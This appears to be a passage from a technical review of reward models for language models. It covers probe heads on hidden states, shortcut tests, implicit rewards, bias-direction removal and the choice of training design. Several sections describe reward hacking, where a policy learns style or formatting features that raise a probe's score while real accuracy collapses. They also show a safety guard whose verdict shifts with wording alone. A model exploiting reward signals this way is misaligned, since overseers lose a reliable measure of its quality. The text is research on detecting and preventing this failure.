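The researcher then trains on several datasets and tests on one that supplied no training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows why a random split is not enough. Of the 17 datasets it uses to test detectors for malicious prompts, 11 contain only one label, so a classifier can get those right just by recognizing the dataset. According to David and Fomin, AUROC in that study was 8 to 16 points lower on held-out datasets than in ordinary cross-validation.

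If accuracy falls to about 50%, what the head learned doesn't apply to the new dataset. If it falls well below 50%, the head has probably learned a shortcut that favors the wrong answer in the new dataset, as in the second and third test pairs of the length example. If accuracy stays high, the head may have learned the intended concept, or all the datasets may share a shortcut.

When a probe does worse on a new dataset, refitting it at the same layer with a few hundred labels from that dataset helps find the cause. If the refitted probe does well on other pairs from the dataset, the layer contained useful information and the old weights were wrong for the new data. If it fails, the layer may lack that information in linear form, and it makes sense to try other layers.

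#### Removing the suspected feature

If length is the suspect, the researcher finds a direction u of length 1 that predicts it and removes that direction from every hidden state:

h′ = h − (h·u)·u

In the length example, u is (1, 0). With only the quality entry left, the original probe gives every test pair a score of 0.25 and ranks all of them correctly. With real hidden states, the researcher should also refit the head, since other directions may still contain information about length.

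If removing the direction lowers accuracy on the training dataset and raises it on the new one, that is strong evidence of a shortcut. If accuracy falls on both, the direction probably also contained useful information. If accuracy changes on neither, the head either didn't depend on the feature or can still read it from other directions. *One Bias After Another* uses a similar removal to correct reward models.

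Finding a shortcut does not prove that it causes the failure. David and Fomin note that *When Benchmarks Lie* identified dataset-specific features, but that these did not explain the drop in performance on held-out datasets.

#### A causal check

The final test is to change the suspected feature and measure the effect on the score. The simplest way is to edit the text, for example by making an answer longer without changing its content. If the score rises consistently, the head rewards length. If it doesn't, length may only have been correlated with what the head uses.

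Another test is to alter the hidden states directly. Karne added the average difference between two wordings to Qwen3Guard's hidden states and left the text unchanged. The guard had flagged 26% of the requests that Gemma answered, but now flagged all of them. Adding a direction computed only from differently worded *harmless* requests raised the rate to 96%, while a random direction of the same size left it at 26%. When Karne removed the harm direction from the wording direction, the rate was still 85%. The guard's verdict therefore depends on wording, though Karne points out that other directions may still contain information about harm.

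For a reward head, the researcher should make this change before the layer the head reads, since at that layer the result would only reflect the head's weights. If adding a length direction earlier shifts the score much more than adding random directions of the same size, the layers in between pass information about length to the head. The strength of the change also needs a limit, because when Karne doubled it, even random directions began to damage the guard.

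## Building reward models that hold up on new data

The harm a shortcut does depends on whether developers use the score to rank unseen pairs, pick the best of N answers, or train a language model (the policy) to write answers that score well. Each use puts more pressure on the reward model than the one before.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that raises its score by 5 points without making it better. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so accuracy on pairs barely changes. In Best-of-16 sampling, the phrase turns up among the samples for 1.6% of prompts, and the answer containing it will usually win. Training is far worse. Developers normally subtract a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model, and the policy that does best under this penalty has a simple form:

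new probability of an answer ∝ original probability · e^(score/β)

With β at 0.5, the phrase multiplies the odds of an answer by e^10, or about 22,000, so the ideal policy would use it in 96% of its answers. A reward model can therefore do well on pairs and still fail in training. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee better selection, as the Best-of-N results of the Qwen3-VL heads showed.

### A head or the model's own probabilities

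A language model can also act as a reward model without any head. Its implicit reward, which DPO trains, measures how much more probable an answer has become under the trained model π than under the original model π_ref:

r = β · log(π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt))

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the implicit reward with an ordinary linear head. Both used the same starting models, preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss. They concluded that the implicit reward depends more on the exact words of an answer than the linear head does.

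A reward head can correctly rank answers it wasn't trained on in cases where the implicit reward can't. Suppose the hidden states are frozen and the only training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". Training the implicit reward raises the output score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but doesn't change the output scores of "Sure" and "Never". The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" therefore stay equal, so they can't be used to rank the two answers. Training a reward head instead changes its weights in the direction of the difference between the hidden states for "Yes" and "No". If the hidden state is (2, 1) after the model reads "Yes" and (0, 1) after "No", the head's weights become proportional to (2, 0). If the hidden states for "Sure" and "Never" are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), their rewards are proportional to 3 and 1, which is the right order.

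Razin and colleagues prove that, with frozen hidden states and one-token answers, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on answers that did not appear in training, however good the hidden states are. A reward head can do better if the hidden states place similar answers close together.

With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. When training raises the probability of a chosen answer, the effect on a new answer is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each answer. Each term is the similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

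coefficient = s − p − q + o

Here s is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, p and q are the probabilities of each token in the other's position, and o measures how much the model's predictions for the two positions overlap. Suppose the model predicts "great" with probability 0.5, "excellent" with 0.4 and "fine" with 0.1 in both positions, so that o is 0.42. If the chosen answer contains "great", another answer with "great" gets a coefficient of 0.42, but one with "excellent" gets −0.48, because raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of its synonyms.

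In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected answers were four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of these answers, heads were 100% accurate and implicit rewards were about 2% accurate. The result is striking but narrow, because all the prompts shared the same few answers, and implicit rewards that consistently ranked those few in reverse would be enough to produce it.

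The larger experiments used six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained all their weights. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
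| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The reward head generalizes better than the implicit reward to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was 10 points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not determine why. In the last row of the table, training on mathematics did not help either kind of reward with chat, so the choice of training data can matter more than the choice between the two.

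An implicit reward can evidently learn to judge answers without learning to write them. The researchers trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the head, although the model could not write a single correct route. This counts against the popular rival explanation that an implicit reward has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them.

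The proof assumes only that the hidden states are fixed, so it applies to a head on any layer of a frozen model. The experiments used only the last layer, so they give no reason to prefer it to a middle layer.

### Protecting the hidden states during fine-tuning

A new reward head starts with random weights, and training the whole network through it can damage useful features that the network already has. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the part of the model that predicts the next token. It shares its hidden states with the reward head, and both train together:

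loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss

If fine-tuning destroyed the information needed to write text, the text loss would rise. Of the three text losses tested, two were based on DPO. The third and simplest only raises the probability of the chosen answers, and it proved the most stable. The table shows accuracy after training on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection. The last two columns show accuracy on datasets from other sources.

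| Reward model | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, nonlinear head | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Three fine-tuned models combined | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| Full fine-tuning with text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The text loss, which needs only one model, does about as well on MT-Bench as combining three. Its 6-point gain on HHH-Alignment is uncertain because that dataset has only 221 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points.

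The first two rows matter more for anyone considering a frozen backbone. With 400,000 training pairs, full fine-tuning beat the frozen model by 8.3 points on held-out pairs but by only 1.7 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it led by 4.9 points on held-out pairs, 1.7 on HHH-Alignment and 0.9 on MT-Bench. Much of the gain from fine-tuning is therefore specific to the training data, especially when data is limited. But ten times as much data did not improve the frozen model's accuracy on held-out pairs (63.9% and 63.8%), so its features had reached their limit. A head on a middle layer might have raised that limit, but Yang and colleagues did not try one.

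The paper also reports that the text loss reduces overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls, in both Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The experiments measured real quality with a larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. The smaller models learned from a sample of the same data, so this measure could miss any bias in that data.

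One such bias is a preference for neat formatting. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a later 2-billion-parameter model from this line of work was right on only 39.1% of pairs in which the worse answer had the better formatting. The head can still reward the wrong features even when the model's features are kept intact.

### Removing a direction from the reward

*One Bias After Another* removes such biases from finished reward models without retraining. To correct for length, the researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model rewrite them at about 477 words. They ran both versions through the reward model and averaged the last token's final hidden state over each set. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p for verbosity. For each new answer, they subtracted the hidden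 state's component along p before applying the head, as in the test for a suspected feature. To correct several biases at once, they first made the directions perpendicular to each other so that no component would be subtracted twice.

When the head is linear, all of this amounts to changing its weights once:

w′ = w − (w·p)p

Suppose the hidden state's two entries are length and quality, and the head is w = (1, 2). If p is (1, 0), removing it from the head leaves (0, 2), which gives length no weight and keeps the full weight on quality. But if the longer answers used to find p were also better, p might be (0.8, 0.6). The new head would then be (−0.6, 0.8), which penalizes length and loses more than half of the weight on quality. The pairs of answers used to find p must therefore differ only in length.

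The table shows how often five reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one of normal length, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
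| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The four newer models gave correct solutions lower scores for being long, the opposite of the bias people usually expect. Removing the length direction helped all four, though Skywork-Llama-8B improved only slightly. DeBERTa had appeared to do well on long solutions only because it favored length, and without that bias it could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

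The same method worked for expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models preferred it to an incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. After the correction, this penalty was within 4 points of zero in every model. In multiple-choice tests, the correction also reduced position bias, a preference for options listed first or last, in three of the five models.

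The length correction had small but not negligible side effects. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. The researchers count the average drop as no worse than before, but they allow a loss of up to 5 points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

The length correction improved Best-of-N sampling modestly. With 64 solutions per mathematics problem, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2. On open-ended requests, with a direction refitted to similar prompts, the correction improved the selected answers for four models and worsened them for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

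#### Where it fails

The method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. On one set of questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose a user's wrong suggestion 55.4% of the time when it would otherwise have chosen correctly. Removing the agreement direction lowered this only to 52.4%. It also reduced how often the model chose a user's correct suggestion when it would otherwise have been wrong, from 78.0% to 19.6%. Agreement looks much the same in the hidden state whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it also removes useful information from correct suggestions.

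The researchers also say that sensitivity to model style is hard to correct linearly. They measured this sensitivity as the correlation between a text's reward and how much more probable the text is under one language model than under others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 for one pair of reward model and language model. Their evidence that a single direction can't capture style is weak. After they removed one direction, a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting style fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. For length, which they consider easy to remove, the AUROC after removal was 0.51–0.77. Style may be easier to remove than they suggest, although a direction that predicts style isn't necessarily the one that affects the reward.

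*One Bias After Another* also warns that correcting one bias can push a policy toward another. If longer answers no longer get higher rewards, for example, a policy might start using confident wording instead. A corrected reward model needs tests for the other known biases too.

### Removing features in early layers

Formatting is harder to isolate near the end of the network, where the model has combined it with content. Sun and colleagues therefore intervened in the early layers, using sparse autoencoders trained on the original language model. They generated 500 pairs of answers. Each pair had the same content, with one answer in Markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and the other in plain text. For each feature, they measured how much more active it was on the Markdown version and how consistent this difference was. They then set the ten most reliable formatting features to zero whenever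 the reward model scored an answer, and passed the rebuilt hidden states to the next layer.

The table shows RM-Bench results averaged over six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. In the benchmark's easy pairs, the better answer also has better formatting. In normal pairs, both answers have the same formatting, and in hard pairs, the worse answer has better formatting.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
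|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features removed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Removing the features narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs from 42 to 30 points, so most of the formatting bias remained. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point. The method is useful mainly where a policy could exploit formatting, or where the formatting of good answers varies.

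For the last row, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the hidden states. They conclude from the collapse that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, but the comparison is unfair. They subtracted the same vector from every answer, whether or not it used Markdown, so in a linear network the difference between two answers would not change. They also subtracted a vector at each target layer, and because the residual stream carries each change into the next layer, the changes added up. The subtractions probably pushed the hidden states far outside their normal range. Removing only each answer's own component along the direction of the average difference, as *One Bias After Another* does, would be a better comparison.

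Most of the formatting features found were in layers 1 to 3 of 32, but the search covered only the first ten layers because the autoencoders reconstructed later hidden states poorly. Information about formatting is therefore available well before the middle layers, and a reward head placed in the middle layers will still receive it.

Features found in one reward model did not transfer safely to others. Applying Skywork's features to another model, Tulu, raised accuracy on hard pairs by 28 points but lowered it on easy pairs from 91.9% to 54.2%. The features should come from the model that needs correcting.

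### Probes as a test of reward models

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which qualities a reward model can recognize. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, a benchmark that tests for six: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they train a linear classifier on the frozen reward model's final hidden state, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 rated answers. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels per quality and a hard version with three.

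The best 8-billion-parameter model in their main comparison averaged 79.6% accuracy on the easy version. No model ranked high on all six qualities, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of training for several objectives at once. But most of these accuracies are probably close to what a classifier would get by always choosing the most common label. Two unrelated reward models, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, have practically the same six accuracies in a different order: 54.5%, 71.7%, 74.5%, 72.5%, 90.9% and 82.2%. Such a match would be very unlikely unless both classifiers always gave the same answer for each quality and one row of the table had its columns in the wrong order. Those six values average 74.4%, so the best model would be only 5 points ahead of a classifier that had learned nothing. Harmlessness is the exception, with most of the 8-billion-parameter models reaching 80–91%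 against a probable baseline of 54.5%.

#### Predicting the results of training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their probes predict how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama backbones and five dataset sizes from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. For all six qualities, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained policy's answers beat the original policy's.

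With ten models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. A larger problem is that the ten models differ mainly in how much data they were trained on, so anything that improves with more data would correlate with the results, including plain accuracy on preference pairs. To show that the probes help developers choose between reward models, researchers would have to compare models of different designs and test whether the probes predict the outcome better than pair accuracy does.

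#### Skipping unfamiliar answers

The same hidden states can also indicate when not to trust a score. For each quality, the researchers group the hidden states of rated answers and compute the center of each group. During training, they measure the distance from every new answer to the nearest center:

distance = |h − c|

If it exceeds a threshold, training skips that answer. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, against about 57% for ordinary training and 54.3% when training skipped the same number of answers at random. These win rates come from a single training run.

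The distance to the harmlessness centers is computed without the reward head, so a short distance cannot show that the reward relies on harmlessness, though Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. A request for bomb-making instructions will be close to those centers simply because the harmlessness data contain similar requests. The result fits a more modest interpretation just as well, which is that the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike any in the rated data, and skipping those answers removes some bad training signals. A builder can use the same check with a middle-layer head but has to set the threshold again for each layer.

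### An accurate probe that failed as a training reward

The clearest warning against using a probe as a reward comes from a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). The task was Countdown, in which a model combines three or four numbers to reach a target and a program can check every answer exactly. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B after reinforcement learning with this program as the reward. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning, at layer 16 of 24 (relative depth 0.67), predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.98.

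Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when the students used the same probe as the training reward, accuracy fell by 25 points, or by 22 points when they started from an earlier version of the model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The students attribute the loss of accuracy to features of style and structure that correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data. The policy learned to produce these features without the correct answers.

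This is the danger from the example with the rare phrase. Among 16 ordinary attempts, the right style and the right answer mostly occur together, so the probe can rely on either. Training breaks this correlation because it rewards whatever the probe detects.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training changed the role of the probe's direction. Before training on the probe's score, adding the direction to the hidden states affected accuracy no more than adding a random one. After training, it raised accuracy by 8 points more than a random one did. The earlier test used 97 partial solutions, so the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points. If the later test was of similar size, the change could easily be due to chance.

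Some safer arrangements gave the program's verdict priority over the probe's score. Multiplying the two, for example, prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward. Accuracy on the first answer rose by 2.8 points, which was not statistically significant. This method doesn't work for most human preferences, because no program can check whether an answer is helpful.

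The project was small, using one arithmetic task and a model with half a billion parameters. The students repeated the selection experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the probe gained 8.6 points, but they did not repeat the reward experiment. The collapse proves only that an accurate probe can fail as a reward.

### A reward model that follows the policy

Huang and colleagues also let the reward depend on the policy's hidden states, but in their experiments training improved. Their starting point is that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change. Their reward model, R2M, therefore combines its own reading of an answer with the policy's last-layer hidden states for the same text. An attention module selects what is useful from those states, and a weight ω controls how much they count:

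combined state = (1 − ω) · state with policy information + ω · original state

At the start of training, ω is 1, so the score doesn't depend on the policy's states. ω then falls gradually. After each round of policy training, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as chosen and rejected, and updates the attention module and the head on these pairs. An extra loss term spreads out the scores within each group of answers. The large network inside the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little computation.

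The table compares R2M with the same reinforcement learning method using a fixed reward model. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, are adjusted for length.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 21.9% | 28.4% |
| Head updated, without policy states | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% |

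Updating the head alone accounts for about half of the gain with either model. The policy's hidden states account for the rest, and replacing them with random noise in the Llama experiment lowered the win rate to 25.4%. R2M was also more accurate than the original reward model on UltraFeedback test pairs, scoring 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with Llama, compared with 72.3% for the original. The training prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so these figures don't measure accuracy on a new dataset.

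R2M's main risk is that it receives no new human labels. If it starts giving high scores to a trick, answers that use the trick will become the "chosen" examples and strengthen the preference. That did not visibly happen here. An outside judge preferred the answers, and Llama's were slightly shorter than with the fixed reward model. R2M differs from the Countdown probe in ways that could explain why it held up. Its reward also comes from a separate 8-billion-parameter model that reads the text, and its head keeps changing. No experiment separates these explanations. Huang and colleagues also used only the policy's last layer, so it is unknown whether a middle layer would work better.

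### Choosing a design and testing it

Developers should gather three sets of test data before designing a reward model: one outside dataset for choosing settings, another for the final test, and a few hundred labeled answers from the assistant that will use the reward model.

**A single middle-layer head** is a sensible start with a few hundred to a few thousand labels, particularly if the task is unusual or memory is limited. The builder should try layers from about halfway through the model to the last. Before trusting the result, the builder should compare the chosen head with a last-layer head and a length-based rule on the final test dataset, then repeat the comparison on pairs of equal length. If the two heads tie, the middle-layer head is still the better choice because it needs less computation, but its lead on the training data is no reason to choose it if the last-layer head does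 better on the new data.

Combining **several layers** is worth trying when the best layer changes from one dataset to the next, or when the inputs vary as much as jailbreaks do. Three or four layers are enough for a first attempt. Accuracy should be measured on each held-out dataset separately, because the main reason to combine layers is to avoid a bad failure on one kind of input, and an average can hide such a failure. If the worst result does not improve, the single head is preferable because it is easier to inspect and correct.

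**Full fine-tuning** makes sense with tens of thousands of pairs or more, once extra labels no longer improve the frozen head. Adding a text loss like the one Yang and colleagues used is an easy precaution. The builder should keep the frozen head as a baseline and measure how much fine-tuning improves accuracy over it, both on pairs held out from the training data and on new datasets. If nearly all of the gain disappears on new datasets, more varied pairs will probably help more than further training. The builder also has to repeat the layer sweep on the fine-tuned network.

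If these tests reveal a bias toward length, hedging or position, changing the head's weights is the easiest correction to try. The builder should then test both pairs in which the feature favors the better answer and pairs in which it favors the worse one, because the correction may only move errors from one group to the other without making the reward model more accurate.

Developers can test a reward model for Best-of-N sampling by having it choose among 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers from the actual assistant, then having people or an independent judge rate the chosen answers. The reward model's scores for those answers will rise with N even if the answers don't improve. If the ratings stop rising, N should stay below the value where that happens.

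Training a policy requires a short trial run in addition to these tests. During the trial, people regularly rate new answers without seeing their scores, and the run stops if the score rises while the ratings fall. A separate frozen backbone is the safer default, because the policy can then influence the score only through its text, and the builder can refit the head on newly labeled answers as the policy changes. If a program can check the answers, the builder should base the reward on its results and use the probe only to choose among finished answers.
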